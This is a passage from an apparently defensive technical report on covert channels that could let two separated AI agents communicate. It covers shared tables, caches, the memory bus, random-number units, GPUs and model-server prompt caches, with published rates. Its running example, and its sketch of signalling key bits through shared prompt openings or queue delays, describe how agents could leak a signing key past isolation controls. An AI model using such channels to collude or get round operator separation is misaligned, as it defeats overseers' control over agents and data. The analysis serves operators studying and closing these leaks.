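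Salaün suggested a separate, protected table for each guest, which Xen's developers had already considered. In *Xen Security meeting summary* (Ian, 2005), a developer wrote that the team had tried private tables and measured a loss of performance. They kept the shared table, although he recognised it as a potential covert channel. In another mailing-list exchange, *Xen memory management* (2006), a participant saw no benefit to a guest in reading another guest's entries, but expected separate tables to take up substantially more space. Limiting the rate of updates was another option, though it might slow network traffic.

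Ian also argued that guests sharing a memory hierarchy had "huge" covert channels anyway. If so, closing the table alone would not protect the signing key. But this depends on how the operator configures the machine. If the company gave A and B separate processors and reduced their sharing of caches and memory paths, the table could become the fastest channel left. The 2006 exchange also included a suggestion to write programs that exploited the channels to measure their rates, since developers needed estimates of those rates before deciding which channels to restrict.

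### Four families of storage channel

The trace buffer is one of a family of channels that use diagnostic information. Three other families use shared pools, leftover data, and the identifiers or results that a system returns.

#### Diagnostics and performance counters

A can signal to B through a diagnostic channel by influencing a number that B can see, such as the processor load that PR/SM's global performance data authority reveals, even if A can't choose the bytes that B reads. *MeMoir* (2024) demonstrated this with memory usage. A program inside a Linux virtual machine on Windows changed how much memory it used, and a receiver on the host read the virtual machine's total from the system's process statistics, with an error rate below 5 per cent.

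That experiment sent data from a virtual machine to its host, so it does not show that one guest could send data to another. B would need a way to see the host's figures. An operator might provide one by giving B a monitoring tool that reports how busy the server is, perhaps so that B can schedule its work.

#### Exhaustion of shared pools

Loepere's disk channel works because one program can use up something that another needs. Any table of limited size can be used the same way. In one of Gligor's examples, the receiver creates processes until the system's process table is full. The sender then either deletes one of them or leaves them all. The receiver tries to create another process and learns one bit from whether it succeeds.

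Using measurements from Secure Xenix on an IBM PS/2 personal computer, Gligor calculates a capacity of 47.63 bits per second for a similar channel through the *inode table*, where a Unix system keeps information about files in use. Even at that rate, the signing key would cross in under six seconds. A microVM has its own process and inode tables, which removes these two channels between guests, but guests may still share a limited pool of memory, disk space or network connections on the host.

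Features that move memory between guests can create such a pool. In *Xen on /. again* (2005), a mailing-list discussion, developers considered whether guests could signal by allocating and freeing memory pages. Xen guests could see real page numbers, so the pages one guest received might reveal what another had released. One participant admitted to not having considered before that guests could do this through Xen's balloon driver, which returns memory to the hypervisor and later reclaims it. Another message in the thread called eliminating covert channels infeasible and not worth pursuing.

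A lock is like a pool of one item, since a program that holds it can make another wait or fail. *MES-Attacks* (2022) used locks and other synchronisation objects to send data across sandbox boundaries and between virtual machines. The channels between virtual machines needed an object that both sides could reach through the host. Some of the file-lock channels used read-only shared files. A builder who gives A and B read-only access to the same package directory therefore needs to check whether they can lock files in it.

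Programs can sometimes detect a shared memory effect without a clock. Swaminathan (2025), in *Exploiting Page Faults for Covert Communication*, built a channel without timers between two processes that shared two pages of memory. It used page faults, which occur when a program needs a page that is not available in memory. Such a channel matters more for containers than for partitions with separate memory.

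#### Data left after reuse

PR/SM clears memory before reassigning it. Without that step, A could fill a block with a message and release it for B to read. The same applies to disks, network cards and every other component with its own storage.

Identifying all of that storage can be hard. *ZombieLoad* (2019) describes a processor flaw that let a program sample data from other programs running on the same physical core. The experiment used the flaw to send data between two virtual machines, and it worked both on a laboratory computer and in a public cloud. The receiver recovered the sampled values by timing cache accesses, so this was not purely a storage channel. But the data came from inside the processor, where clearing a partition's ordinary memory would not necessarily remove it.

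#### Identifiers and results that depend on others

Many systems number new objects in order. If two programs share an operating system, the receiving program can create a process, wait, and create another. A gap between the two process numbers means that another program created a process in the meantime. Gligor puts the capacity of this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second on most systems of the time.

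Error codes can reveal a neighbouring guest even when the system blocks direct requests for that information. *Profiling User Activities On Guest OSes in a Virtual Machine Environment* (Perla, 2008) examined a Xen call for mapping memory that another guest had offered to share. The hypervisor returned a particular error if the other guest did not exist, so a guest could find its neighbours by trying different identification numbers. Xen also had an official way to check whether a guest existed. Perla notes that a security module might filter official listings, but that would not by itself change the error code.

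Perla wanted only to identify other guests, but the same behaviour could also support a slow covert channel if A could restart its partition. Xen gave each guest a new, higher number when it booted, so B could detect a restart by checking whether A's old number still worked.

The order of results can also carry information. Gligor describes a disk whose arm serves requests as it sweeps in one direction, then reverses. A's request can leave the arm on either side of its previous position. If B then makes two requests, one towards each end of the disk, the order in which they finish reveals where A sent the arm. Gligor lists this as a timing channel, but B needs only the order, not the duration. *System and method for reducing storage channels in disk systems*, by Karger, Mason and colleagues, classes channels in disk systems as storage channels.

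### Why partition designs left them open

McIntosh and Ruzek describe partition security in terms of the resources that the platform assigns to each operating system. The trace buffer belonged to the hypervisor and existed for debugging, so an analyst could check every assigned processor, memory region and device without checking the buffer. An analyst using Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, a method for listing what programs can read and change, would also miss it unless they included the debugging calls.

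The trace buffer included parameters chosen by the calling partition. Any partition could retrieve the trace, which presumably made failures easier to diagnose but gave ordinary workloads access to information intended for engineers. Designers may also treat diagnostic data as safe because it describes the system's operation rather than a customer's files.

An evaluation can also overlook such a channel. Kurth wrote the POWER4 security target in 2003, and a year later the patent application stated that all logically partitioned platforms had a hypervisor trace facility. The evaluated POWER4 machines may therefore have had this channel even though they did not let partitions share processors, memory or slots, and tests of those restrictions would not have found it.

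Services that operators add to support the agents can create the same problem in an agent sandbox. One example was the package service through which OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages. In the two-agent case, the company would need to check crash reports, usage dashboards, quota errors and package caches as well as the agents' disks and network connections. For each reply B can receive, the reviewer should ask whether anything A does could change it.

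## Timing channels through shared processors, memory and devices

A and B would still compete for the same hardware even if the hypervisor had no shared tables or buffers. The two-agent example used the memory path, but processors, caches and devices can carry signals in much the same way.

The resources differ in how close together A and B have to run, how quickly the effect appears and fades, and how much other activity disturbs it.

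### Processor time and shared cores

When partitions A and B take turns on one processor core, B can't run during A's turn. If a program in B keeps reading the clock, the time jumps forward whenever B loses the core. A can signal to B by using its whole turn, which lengthens the jump, or by going idle early, which shortens it. The hypervisor and any other partitions on the core also cause jumps. This channel is slow because turns are long by a processor's standards. *Hello from the Other Side* (Maurice, Weber and colleagues, 2017) puts the usual rate of timer interrupts, which drive most scheduling, at between 1 and 1,000 per second.

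*Simultaneous multithreading*, which Intel sells as hyper-threading, lets one core run two streams of instructions at once. The streams share the core's arithmetic units and its smallest cache. If A fills the multiplication unit, B's multiplications are delayed, and B can time the delay. The channel has little noise because no third program can use the core while both streams are running. Wu, Xu and Wang report in *Whispers in the Hyper-space* (2012) that cache channels on hyper-threaded processors reached hundreds of kilobytes per second, and that operators of virtual machines commonly turned hyper-threading off to prevent them. An operator who keeps it on can avoid this contention by never letting two partitions run on the same core at the same time.

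Placing partitions on separate cores does not close every channel inside the processor. *On Abnormal Execution Timing of Conditional Jump Instructions* (2026) describes a channel between two physical cores of one machine that used variations in how long conditional jumps take to execute. It carried up to 16.14 Mbit/s, with an error rate of 4.54 per cent. The sender and receiver also had to synchronise, and the paper suggests methods such as an atomic operation on a shared variable, which partitions with separate memory can't use, and contention for a cache, which they can. The paper does not show that a channel between two virtual machines could reach the same speed.

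### Caches

A cache consists of many small *sets*, and the hardware can store the data from a given memory address in only one of them. Each set typically holds 8 blocks in the smallest cache and 12 to 20 in the largest. If A loads enough blocks that belong in one set, the hardware has to evict B's. When B next reads its blocks, they arrive late because they have to come from main memory. Researchers call this method *Prime+Probe*. Any other program that uses the same set adds noise.

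Wu and colleagues credit Wang and Lee with pointing out, in 2006, that software isolation between virtual machines could leave cache channels open. In 2009, Ristenpart and colleagues built a cache channel on EC2, Amazon's cloud service. According to Wu and colleagues, it carried 0.2 bits per second. At that rate, sending the signing key would take about 21 minutes. Xu and colleagues later reached 3.20 bits per second on EC2 with 9.28 per cent of the bits wrong, which Wu and colleagues calculate is equivalent to 1.77 bits per second without errors. Such low rates encouraged the belief that covert channels could do little harm in a cloud.

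Wu and colleagues blamed the low rates largely on the method. The early protocols needed the sender and receiver to alternate strictly, each leaving the cache in the state the other needed. Hypervisors rarely schedule two virtual machines this way, and a third one running in between destroys the signal. In Xu's study, only 10.5 per cent of the receiver's measurements on EC2 were usable. A virtual machine also has no access to the real addresses of its memory, so the early cloud channels could not target particular cache sets and had to treat the cache as two large regions. Wu and colleagues instead ran the sender and receiver at the same time on different cores and had the receiver average its timings over an interval.

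The channel works across cores because many processors have a *last-level cache* that all the cores on a chip share. On the Intel processors that Maurice and colleagues used, this cache was *inclusive*, meaning that data evicted from it was also removed from the smaller caches. A program on one core could therefore evict data from another core's cache, so giving A and B dedicated cores would not have blocked the channel. Not every processor has an inclusive last-level cache, so rates from these experiments may not apply to other designs.

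Changes to cache design can also add channels. *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs* (2026) examines a last-level cache that saves space by compressing blocks with reference to one another. Decompression adds a delay that the receiver can measure. With error rates just under 1 per cent, this channel carried 2,886.7 kbit/s, compared with 220.2 kbit/s for Prime+Probe. It also caused only 0.38 last-level cache misses per bit, compared with 52.8 for Prime+Probe. Wu and colleagues had suggested that cloud providers look for covert channels by monitoring the processor's count of cache misses, but such a monitor would have far less to detect here.

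### The path to memory

Wu and colleagues found a channel that does not need a shared cache. Processors provide *atomic* operations, which other programs cannot interrupt halfway. On the x86 machines they tested, a rare form of these operations delayed memory accesses across the whole system, even between separate processor chips. The sender performs these operations to transmit a one, and the receiver detects that its own memory accesses take longer. The effect persisted on a newer laboratory server without a single shared memory bus.

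In the laboratory, this channel carried 746.8 bit/s between two virtual machines, with an error rate of 0.09 per cent. On EC2 it began at 343.5 bit/s with 0.39 per cent errors, but started to deteriorate after 12 to 15 transmissions. Wu and colleagues believe that the two virtual machines had used up their scheduling credit, so the Xen hypervisor was giving them less processor time. They strengthened the error correction and slowed the signalling, which gave 107.9 bit/s with 0.75 per cent errors. At that rate, sending the signing key would take 2.4 seconds and sending a 100-megabyte repository would take about 86 days.

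Ordinary memory traffic creates contention too. Requests from different cores pass through a *memory controller*, which schedules them, so B's requests may have to wait behind A's. *Leaky Controller* (2020) presents two covert channels through this component, including one between virtual machines. Cores also share the network that connects them inside the processor, and *Memory Under Siege* (2025), a survey of attacks on memory, lists covert channels through it.

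Memory chips add another timing effect. They store data in rows grouped into banks, and a bank must copy a whole row into a buffer before reading from it. B's next read is fast if its row is still in the buffer, and slower if A has caused another row in the same bank to replace it. A and B don't need to share any memory for this, but their rows must be in the same bank. Other programs using the bank add noise.

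Opening a memory row very often can flip bits in neighbouring rows, a fault called RowHammer. One defence, PRAC, counts how often each row opens and pauses normal traffic for protective refreshes when the count gets too high. A sender can trigger these delays, and a receiver can time them. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports a capacity of 27.8 kbit/s for such a channel. The capacity stayed above 20.9 kbit/s until the noise intensity reached 88 per cent. Using three signal levels instead of two raised the capacity to 46.7 kbit/s, but four levels caused so many symbol errors that it fell to 10.1 kbit/s.

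### Merged pages and shared files

A hypervisor can save memory by finding identical pages in different virtual machines and keeping a single copy. If a virtual machine then writes to the shared page, the hypervisor must first make a private copy, which makes the write noticeably slower. A can therefore signal to B by choosing whether to create a page identical to one of B's. B waits long enough for any merge to happen, then times a write to its page. The wait makes this channel slow, and a third virtual machine with the same page can cause a false signal.

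Once the hypervisor has merged a page, A and B also share its cached copy, which gives them a faster channel. A signals by reading the page or leaving it alone, and B times its own read to tell whether the page was in the cache. In the Flush+Reload method, B removes the data from the cache before each signal. Maurice and colleagues list an earlier result of 298 kilobytes per second, or about 2.4 Mbit/s, for this method between processes on an ordinary machine. They note that some cloud providers turn merging off for security. Turning it off removes both channels, but the machine then needs more memory.

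The file system can reintroduce sharing. A Linux host keeps recently read file data in its *page cache*, so the next program to read the same file gets it from memory instead of disk. If A and B start from the same base image, A can read a rarely used library, and B can detect this because its own first read of that library is faster.

*Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (Abudraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stronger sandboxes prevent timing leaks through shared storage. It compared Docker containers with gVisor, Google's sandbox that handles most system calls in a separate kernel; Kata Containers, which run each container in a microVM; and conventional virtual machines under QEMU and KVM. The timing signal persisted wherever both sides reached the same host data through the host's cache. Direct I/O, which bypasses the cache, and dedicated block devices greatly weakened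 or removed the signal. The paper demonstrated a side channel that distinguished broad types of activity on a WordPress site, but two cooperating agents could use the same effect to communicate.

For the company, the storage configuration would therefore matter more than the change from containers to microVMs. The channel can remain between two Kata sandboxes that use the same image through a shared host filesystem. QEMU's default disk mode also uses the host's page cache. Its `cache=none` mode bypasses that cache, but the host can then no longer serve repeated reads from its own memory.

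B's reads limit this channel because each one loads a page into the cache, and that page can't carry another signal until the host evicts it. Swaminathan found a similar limit in a page-fault channel between two processes. With 32 megabytes of shared memory, 1 per cent of the bits were wrong, compared with 9 per cent with 8 megabytes, probably because the sender had to reuse pages that were already in the cache. A large base image would give A more unused pages.

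### The random-number unit

Many processors contain a circuit that turns electrical noise into random numbers. On Intel's Skylake processors, all cores share one such unit, which keeps a few numbers ready. If a program requests a number when none are left, the request fails and the processor signals the failure. An agent on one core can therefore send a bit to an agent on another by either exhausting the supply, so that the other agent's requests fail, or leaving it alone.

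Evtyushkin and Ponomarev (2016), in *Covert Channels through Random Number Generator*, call the channel through a hardware random number generator a storage channel because the receiver sees directly whether its requests succeed or fail. A less precise clock would therefore not stop it. The receiver must still time its requests, however, because the generator's supply of random numbers refills in about two microseconds. Ordinary programs seldom use the generator, so there is little noise. Graphics work on the same chip delayed requests, but in a test within a single process it reduced the calculated capacity only from 406 to 390 kbit/s.

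Evtyushkin and Ponomarev give a range of 7 to 200 kbit/s for their channel and say it works across virtual machines. They estimated most of that range by taking rates from simpler tests and adjusting them for how much of the time a sender and receiver would be running simultaneously. They estimated 170 and 65 kbit/s for EC2, depending on the protocol, but did not transmit a message there. Their complete transmission, with synchronization and error correction, ran at 6.8 kbit/s between two processes on one machine.

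On Intel processors, a hypervisor can intercept requests to the unit and answer them from its own supply. Evtyushkin and Ponomarev also tried running a background program that constantly drained the unit, so that the receiver almost always saw failures. This reduced the theoretical rate to 0.87 bit/s, which they considered unusable. That rate is too slow for bulk data, but an ideal code could still deliver the signing key in about five minutes. Such a code would be difficult to build, because only 556 of the 50 million zeros they sent arrived correctly.

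### Disks and network cards

Partitions that share a disk, network card, GPU or model server also share its queues. B can send a small request and time the reply, which takes longer if A's requests are ahead in the queue. On a solid-state drive, the delay can outlast A's activity because heavy writing triggers internal housekeeping that slows later requests.

Device timings vary for many other reasons, such as the position of data on a disk or traffic elsewhere on a network, so B may need to average more measurements per bit than it would with a cache.

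### Noise and error correction

The many programs running on a busy cloud server may obscure these signals. In Xu's laboratory tests, adding a single virtual machine with a moderate workload raised the error rate from about 1 per cent to between 20 and 30 per cent.

Maurice and colleagues studied whether error correction could overcome such noise. They found that applying standard codes directly to the data fails, because those codes are designed for channels where every bit arrives, even if some arrive wrong. On a shared machine, the hypervisor may pause the receiver, which then misses bits, or the sender, in which case the receiver records zeros that nobody sent. One missing bit puts all the later bits in the wrong place.

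The protocol first restores the alignment. The receiver requests each short piece of the message by number, and the sender repeats that piece until the receiver requests the next. A check value attached to each piece exposes false zeros. The remaining errors are mostly flipped bits, which a Reed-Solomon code, a standard error-correcting code, can repair.

This protocol carried nine megabytes of image data between two EC2 virtual machines without an error, at 362 kbit/s. When a third virtual machine placed an extreme load on memory, the rate fell to 274 kbit/s but the data still arrived intact. The channel also carried an SSH session, a remote login that even a very small error rate would break. At 362 kbit/s, the 100-megabyte repository would cross in about 37 minutes, compared with 86 days over the memory bus.

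In a laboratory test with KVM, transmission without error correction left 14,841 wrong bits. Devoting 4 per cent of each packet to correction removed all the errors and reduced the transmission rate by about 2 per cent.

Noise can still prevent some transmissions. Before sending, the two virtual machines had to agree on which cache sets to use, which took around three seconds on EC2. They were unlikely to agree if the extreme load was already running. The 274 kbit/s result came from a test in which the load started after they had agreed. *RogueRFM* (2025), which studies a channel through memory refresh management, found that some programs reduced the receiver's accuracy to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Average accuracy with two noisy cores was 83 per cent, and realigning the sender and receiver every 100 bits raised it to 90 per cent.

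An operator who relied on noise would have to keep it high all the time. In the two-agent example, A could wait until the server was quiet and then send the key in less than a millisecond at the rate Maurice and colleagues achieved.

### Published rates

The table converts bytes to bits where necessary. "Laboratory" covers every test outside a commercial cloud, including tests on simulated hardware. The machines and methods differ too much for the table to serve as a ranking.

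| Channel | Source | Setting | Rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-2 cache | Ristenpart and colleagues, reported by Wu and colleagues | Cloud (EC2), between VMs | 0.2 bit/s | Not reported there |
| Level-2 cache | Xu and colleagues, reported by Wu and colleagues | Cloud (EC2), between VMs | 3.20 bit/s | 9.28% |
| Memory bus | Wu and colleagues | Laboratory, between VMs | 746.8 bit/s | 0.09% |
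| Memory bus | Wu and colleagues | Cloud (EC2), between VMs | 343.5 bit/s at first, 107.9 bit/s when throttled | 0.39%, then 0.75% |
| Random-number unit | Evtyushkin and Ponomarev | Laboratory, between processes | 6.8 kbit/s | 0.9% before correction |
| Random-number unit | Evtyushkin and Ponomarev | Estimate for cloud (EC2), no transmission | 65 or 170 kbit/s | None measured |
| Last-level cache | Maurice and colleagues | Laboratory, between processes | 601 kbit/s | 0% after correction |
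| Last-level cache | Maurice and colleagues | Cloud (EC2), between VMs | 362 kbit/s, or 274 kbit/s under extreme load | 0% after correction |
| RowHammer defence | *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* | Laboratory | 27.8 kbit/s (capacity) | Included in capacity |
| Last-level cache, Prime+Probe | *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs* | Laboratory | 220.2 kbit/s | 0.91% |
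| Compressed last-level cache | *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs* | Laboratory | 2,886.7 kbit/s | 0.98% |
| Conditional jumps | *On Abnormal Execution Timing of Conditional Jump Instructions* | Laboratory, between cores | 16.14 Mbit/s | 4.54% |

### Current processors and confidential VMs

The rates measured in the EC2 experiments are not a reliable guide to the behaviour of a server bought in 2026, because cloud providers have since changed their processors, hypervisors and placement rules. Of the older methods, page-cache timing has the best recent support, because Abudraham and colleagues observed it in several kinds of container and virtual machine that operators use today. Prime+Probe still worked in the 2026 tests of compressed caches, but those tests don't establish that it works between virtual machines on a particular commercial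 server. Wu and colleagues found that the memory-bus channel still worked after one change of platform, but they tested it in 2012.

Newer processors have also brought new leaks. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) describes automated tests of processor isolation that ran almost 30 million programs and found four new leaks. One of them, on AMD's Zen 4, let a virtual machine learn any bit of memory that another virtual machine had recently loaded into the cache. The paper treats this leak as a side channel and does not measure its transmission rate. A willing sender would make the attack easier, since A could keep reloading the signing key to keep it in the cache.

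Confidential VMs remove some of the sharing. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, uses encryption keys that the hypervisor never has (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). The hardware also records a single owner for each confidential page. Two confidential VMs therefore can't access the same confidential page on SEV-SNP, according to *CAEC* (2025), which presents a design for letting confidential VMs share memory on Arm processors. This should prevent the hypervisor from merging their private pages, and so close the page-merging channels.

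Contention remains for shared hardware, which can include the last-level cache and the memory controller. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge this about their own design. None of the rates in the table comes from a pair of confidential VMs, so they are no reason to assume that such a pair would leak more slowly than an ordinary one.

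## Timing channels through shared GPUs and model servers

An agent's own programs mostly run on ordinary processors, but its language model usually runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many calculations at once. If a company gives each partition a share of a GPU, the agents can run their own code on it. In the two-agent example, the GPU is behind a model server, so A and B can only send prompts and time the replies. Most of the GPU experiments below assume that the sender and receiver run their own code on the GPU, which gives them much finer control.

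### How operators divide a GPU

With *time slicing*, programs take turns using the whole GPU. B can detect A's turns because B's own work stops during them, as on a shared processor core. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs on the GPU at once, so they compete for its caches and arithmetic units.

Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides a GPU into instances, each with its own computing units. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) explains that each instance also has its own level-2 cache banks, memory controllers, memory address buses and ports to the on-chip network. This separation removes much of the contention that a shared processor would have.

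MIG leaves some hardware shared between instances, including the last level of the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a cache of recent address translations. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024) found that this sharing slows down programs in different instances, which is the kind of effect a receiver can time. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) reports that researchers found the shared TLB on Nvidia's A100 and H100 and used it to build a covert channel between instances. It also lists a TLB channel that reached 81 kbit/s under MPS.

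*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) identifies another shared structure on Nvidia's GH200, which joins a processor and a GPU by a fast link. The GPU has only 256 hardware counters, shared by all MIG instances, to record how often it reads each region of the processor's memory. When a count reaches 256, the driver moves the busy page into the GPU's own memory. A receiver can bring a count close to this threshold and wait. If the sender then uses enough regions to displace that counter, the count restarts and the page does not move when the receiver expects it to.

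This channel carried 8,500 bit/s between MIG instances with a 1.5 per cent error rate. A second channel used the driver, which the instances' containers shared. The driver handles page moves for every instance, so one instance's requests delay another's. This channel reached 8,100 bit/s with a 4 per cent error rate, but worked in only about half of the runs. Giving each partition its own driver would remove the shared driver, but requests might still delay one another in the host software that coordinates the drivers, and all partitions would still share the hardware counters.

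Nvidia told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leakage was coarse-grained and untrusted tenants do not share its NVLink connections. The researchers replied that the attack doesn't require tenants to share NVLink. The coarseness of the leakage is some reason to worry less about a side channel that identifies which program a neighbour is running, but not about a covert channel that could carry the signing key in 0.03 seconds.

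MIG instances also share the chip's power supply. A GPU can run faster for a short time after being idle. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) found that on one GPU, the five steps of work after an idle period ran about 45 ms faster. They did not test this between MIG instances, so their result is a reason to measure power effects between instances but does not show that a channel would work.

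### Channels between separate GPUs

Giving each agent a whole GPU stops agents from sharing a chip. But many servers connect their GPUs with NVLink, which lets one GPU read another's memory through the second GPU's cache. The 2024 survey lists a Prime+Probe channel through this cache at 4 megabytes per second. *Beyond the Bridge* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2024) describes a channel that needs only congestion on the link. *NVBleed* (2025) reports leaks through both delays and traffic counters on two generations of NVLink, and demonstrates two covert channels and a side channel between virtual machines.

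GPUs without NVLink can still interfere with each other in the host's memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, traced a timing channel of this kind to the IOMMU, which keeps its translation tables in host memory. When a GPU writes to many different pages, its IOMMU has to read more of these tables, and those reads appear to delay the other GPU's requests at the memory controller.

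Song and colleagues sent a random 512-bit message at 20 bit/s without an error, though later runs at that rate had error rates of 1 to 2 per cent. Sending the signing key at that rate would take 12.8 seconds. They tested the channel between processes, containers and Unix users, but not between virtual machines. Partitions with separate GPUs could still share a memory controller, however. Turning off address translation removed the signal, but would also remove the IOMMU's protection. Putting the sender and receiver on different memory controllers worked better. A sender on the same controller lengthened the receiver's reads by 336 nanoseconds, while one on a different controller changed them by only 0.3 nanoseconds.

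| Shared path | Source | Setting | Rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-level TLB | *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* | One GPU, with MPS | 81 kbit/s | Not reported there |
| Page-move counters | Nazaraliyev and colleagues | GH200, between MIG instances | 8.5 kbit/s, or 15.5 kbit/s with two sets of counters | 1.5%, or about 5% |
| Driver's handling of page moves | Nazaraliyev and colleagues | GH200, between MIG instances | 8.1 kbit/s | 4% |
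| Cache of a remote GPU | *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* | Between two GPUs | 32 Mbit/s | Not reported there |
| NVLink congestion | Zhang and colleagues | Between two GPUs | 45.5 kbit/s | "Low" |
| Host memory | Song and colleagues | Server with Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, no NVLink | 20, 50 or 100 bit/s | 0–2%, 0.5% or about 9% |

### How a model server handles many callers

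A model server answers a prompt in two stages. In *prefill*, it reads the whole prompt and computes numbers, called keys and values, for each token (a word or piece of a word). In *decoding*, it produces the reply one token at a time, using the keys and values at each step. It stores these in a *key-value cache* to avoid recomputing them.

Model servers such as vLLM, which is open source and widely used, work in steps. Each step takes a batch of requests from the queue, up to a fixed token budget, and releases their outputs when it finishes. The next step starts immediately if any work is waiting. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) describes vLLM's default arrangement as a single pool of cache memory and a first-come, first-served queue, with no quota on each customer's share of the pool. One customer can therefore slow down the others.

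The reuse of prompt openings that *Isonomy* studied also relies on the key-value cache. vLLM divides prompts into blocks of 16 tokens and identifies each block by a hash, a short value computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) points out that the hash doesn't depend on who the customer is, so anyone whose prompt starts with the same blocks can reuse them. Commercial services keep the blocks for between five minutes and a day, according to Sun and Xiao.

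A simple formula describes how long B waits for the first token of a reply:

*T* = *W* + *c*(*n* − *h*)

Here *W* is the time spent in the queue, *n* is the number of tokens in B's prompt, *h* is how many of them the server has already processed, and *c* is the prefill time per token. In Sun and Xiao's measurements on an Nvidia L40S GPU with an eight-billion-parameter model, *c* was about 0.07 ms. A can change *h* by sending the same opening before B does, and *W* by filling the queue. The formula leaves out network delay and the effects of batching, which add noise.

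### What researchers measured

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 commercial services in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, sometimes several times, so that the service might cache it. Another account then sent a prompt with the same first 95 per cent. The researchers compared 250 response times for these matching prompts with 250 for new ones. They reported caching only if a difference that large had less than a one in 100 million chance of occurring without it.

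Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight services. At seven of these, including OpenAI's embedding service, which turns text into lists of numbers, unrelated customers shared the cache. At least five providers made changes after the researchers informed them, such as ending sharing between organisations. The audit is therefore evidence that commercial services have had this leak, but it doesn't establish which ones have it today.

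Many providers now keep a separate cache for each account or organisation, but A and B would still share a cache if the company used one account for both. A reseller can also cause its customers to share a cache by sending their requests under its own credentials. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) investigated this possibility at the gateway OpenRouter, and Sun and Xiao write that they and others have observed such merging at relays in production.

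Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, found that stored prompts were easier to recognise from response times when the shared opening was longer or the model was larger. A faster GPU narrowed the difference in response time, and at high request rates, queueing and batching delays hid it almost completely.

Sun and Xiao showed that a server can leak information even when it is busy. When the server skips processing part of a prompt, every request waiting behind it also finishes earlier. Their attacker surrounded a test prompt with its own short requests and observed which of those requests finished together, so it did not need the test prompt's response time.

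Sun and Xiao measured the test's *advantage*, the probability that it answers "stored" when the text is stored minus the probability that it answers "stored" when the text is not. A perfect test scores 1 and guessing scores 0. When a recorded production workload ran at a quarter to half of the server's capacity, the test prompt's own response time gave an advantage of at most 0.19 for texts of 1,024 tokens. The surrounding requests gave at least 0.98, even for texts as short as 256 tokens. At three quarters of capacity, the advantage from the surrounding requests fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, partly because the server had discarded some of the stored text before the attacker looked for it. Sun and Xiao used their own servers and did not test a commercial service.

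### From side channel to covert channel

These studies of language-model servers concern side channels, and none of their experiments involved sending a message between cooperating callers. Gu and colleagues came close, since they controlled both accounts and, in each successful test, could tell from one account what the other had sent.

*Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a covert channel through an image-generation server that reused earlier work when a new prompt was similar to an earlier one. The sender submitted a prompt containing an unusual word and a marker. Later, the receiver submitted a prompt with the same word and used the response time to tell whether the server had reused earlier work. The receiver then looked for the marker in the image to confirm that the reused work came from the sender.

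The two agents could do much the same through a shared prompt cache. Suppose they both have a list of 256 distinct openings, perhaps from the web pages or code comments that instructed them. For each bit of the key, A sends the corresponding opening if the bit is one and skips it if the bit is zero. B later tries every opening and times the responses. If ones and zeros are equally common, an advantage of 0.98 means that about 1 per cent of the bits are wrong, which an error-correcting code can repair. At one opening per second, B would have the uncorrected key in a little over four minutes.

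A could finish sending before B started, as long as the server still held the text. But each opening would work only once, because B's test also stores it. With openings of 1,024 tokens, A would send about 131,000 tokens for a key with equal numbers of ones and zeros. That might not stand out in the traffic of an agent that reads a large repository.

The agents can also signal through the request queue, which doesn't require their prompts to have any text in common. On Sun and Xiao's server, prefill for a new prompt of 1,024 tokens takes about 68 ms, and requests waiting behind it take that much longer. Agent A can signal by either sending such prompts or staying quiet while agent B times its own requests. Other callers would add noise, and both agents would have to be active at the same time. None of these studies measured a rate for this channel.

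A could also fill the shared pool until the server discarded B's stored text. B would then notice a slower response when it repeated its prompt. This works like Loepere's disk channel, but uses GPU memory instead of a disk.

### What the remedies cost

The usual fix for reuse is to give each tenant a separate cache. vLLM supports this by including an extra value, called a *salt*, in the hash of the first block. Two prompts with different salts never match, even if their text is identical. In the two-agent example, the proxy or another trusted component would have to add the salt, because if the agents' own software chose it, A could use B's salt.

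*CachePrune* (2026) warns that restricting reuse to one user's session drastically lowers the hit rate and increases memory use. Pennas and colleagues measured up to 70 per cent more reuse and 30 per cent lower latency with their system than with separate caches for each user. Those maximum gains are for a service whose many users send similar prompts. Two agents working on different tasks would share little beyond their standing instructions. On the L40S, processing 4,096 tokens of instructions separately for each agent would add roughly 0.3 seconds of GPU time whenever the server had to rebuild the cached copies, and the second copy would take up extra memory.

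Separate caches do not close the queue channel. Sun and Xiao's result that salting leaks nothing assumes a victim whose request lengths and timing do not depend on the secret, but a cooperating sender varies both to signal. With salting, both agents also still share one pool of memory, so they can signal by displacing each other's stored text unless the server gives each agent a fixed allocation.

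Pennas and colleagues designed CacheSolidarity to preserve more reuse. It allows the first match between users, then marks the text and restricts later matches. Sun and Xiao detected that first match with an advantage of about 0.98, and a covert channel needs only one match per text. The marks also revealed, almost as reliably, what another user had sent.

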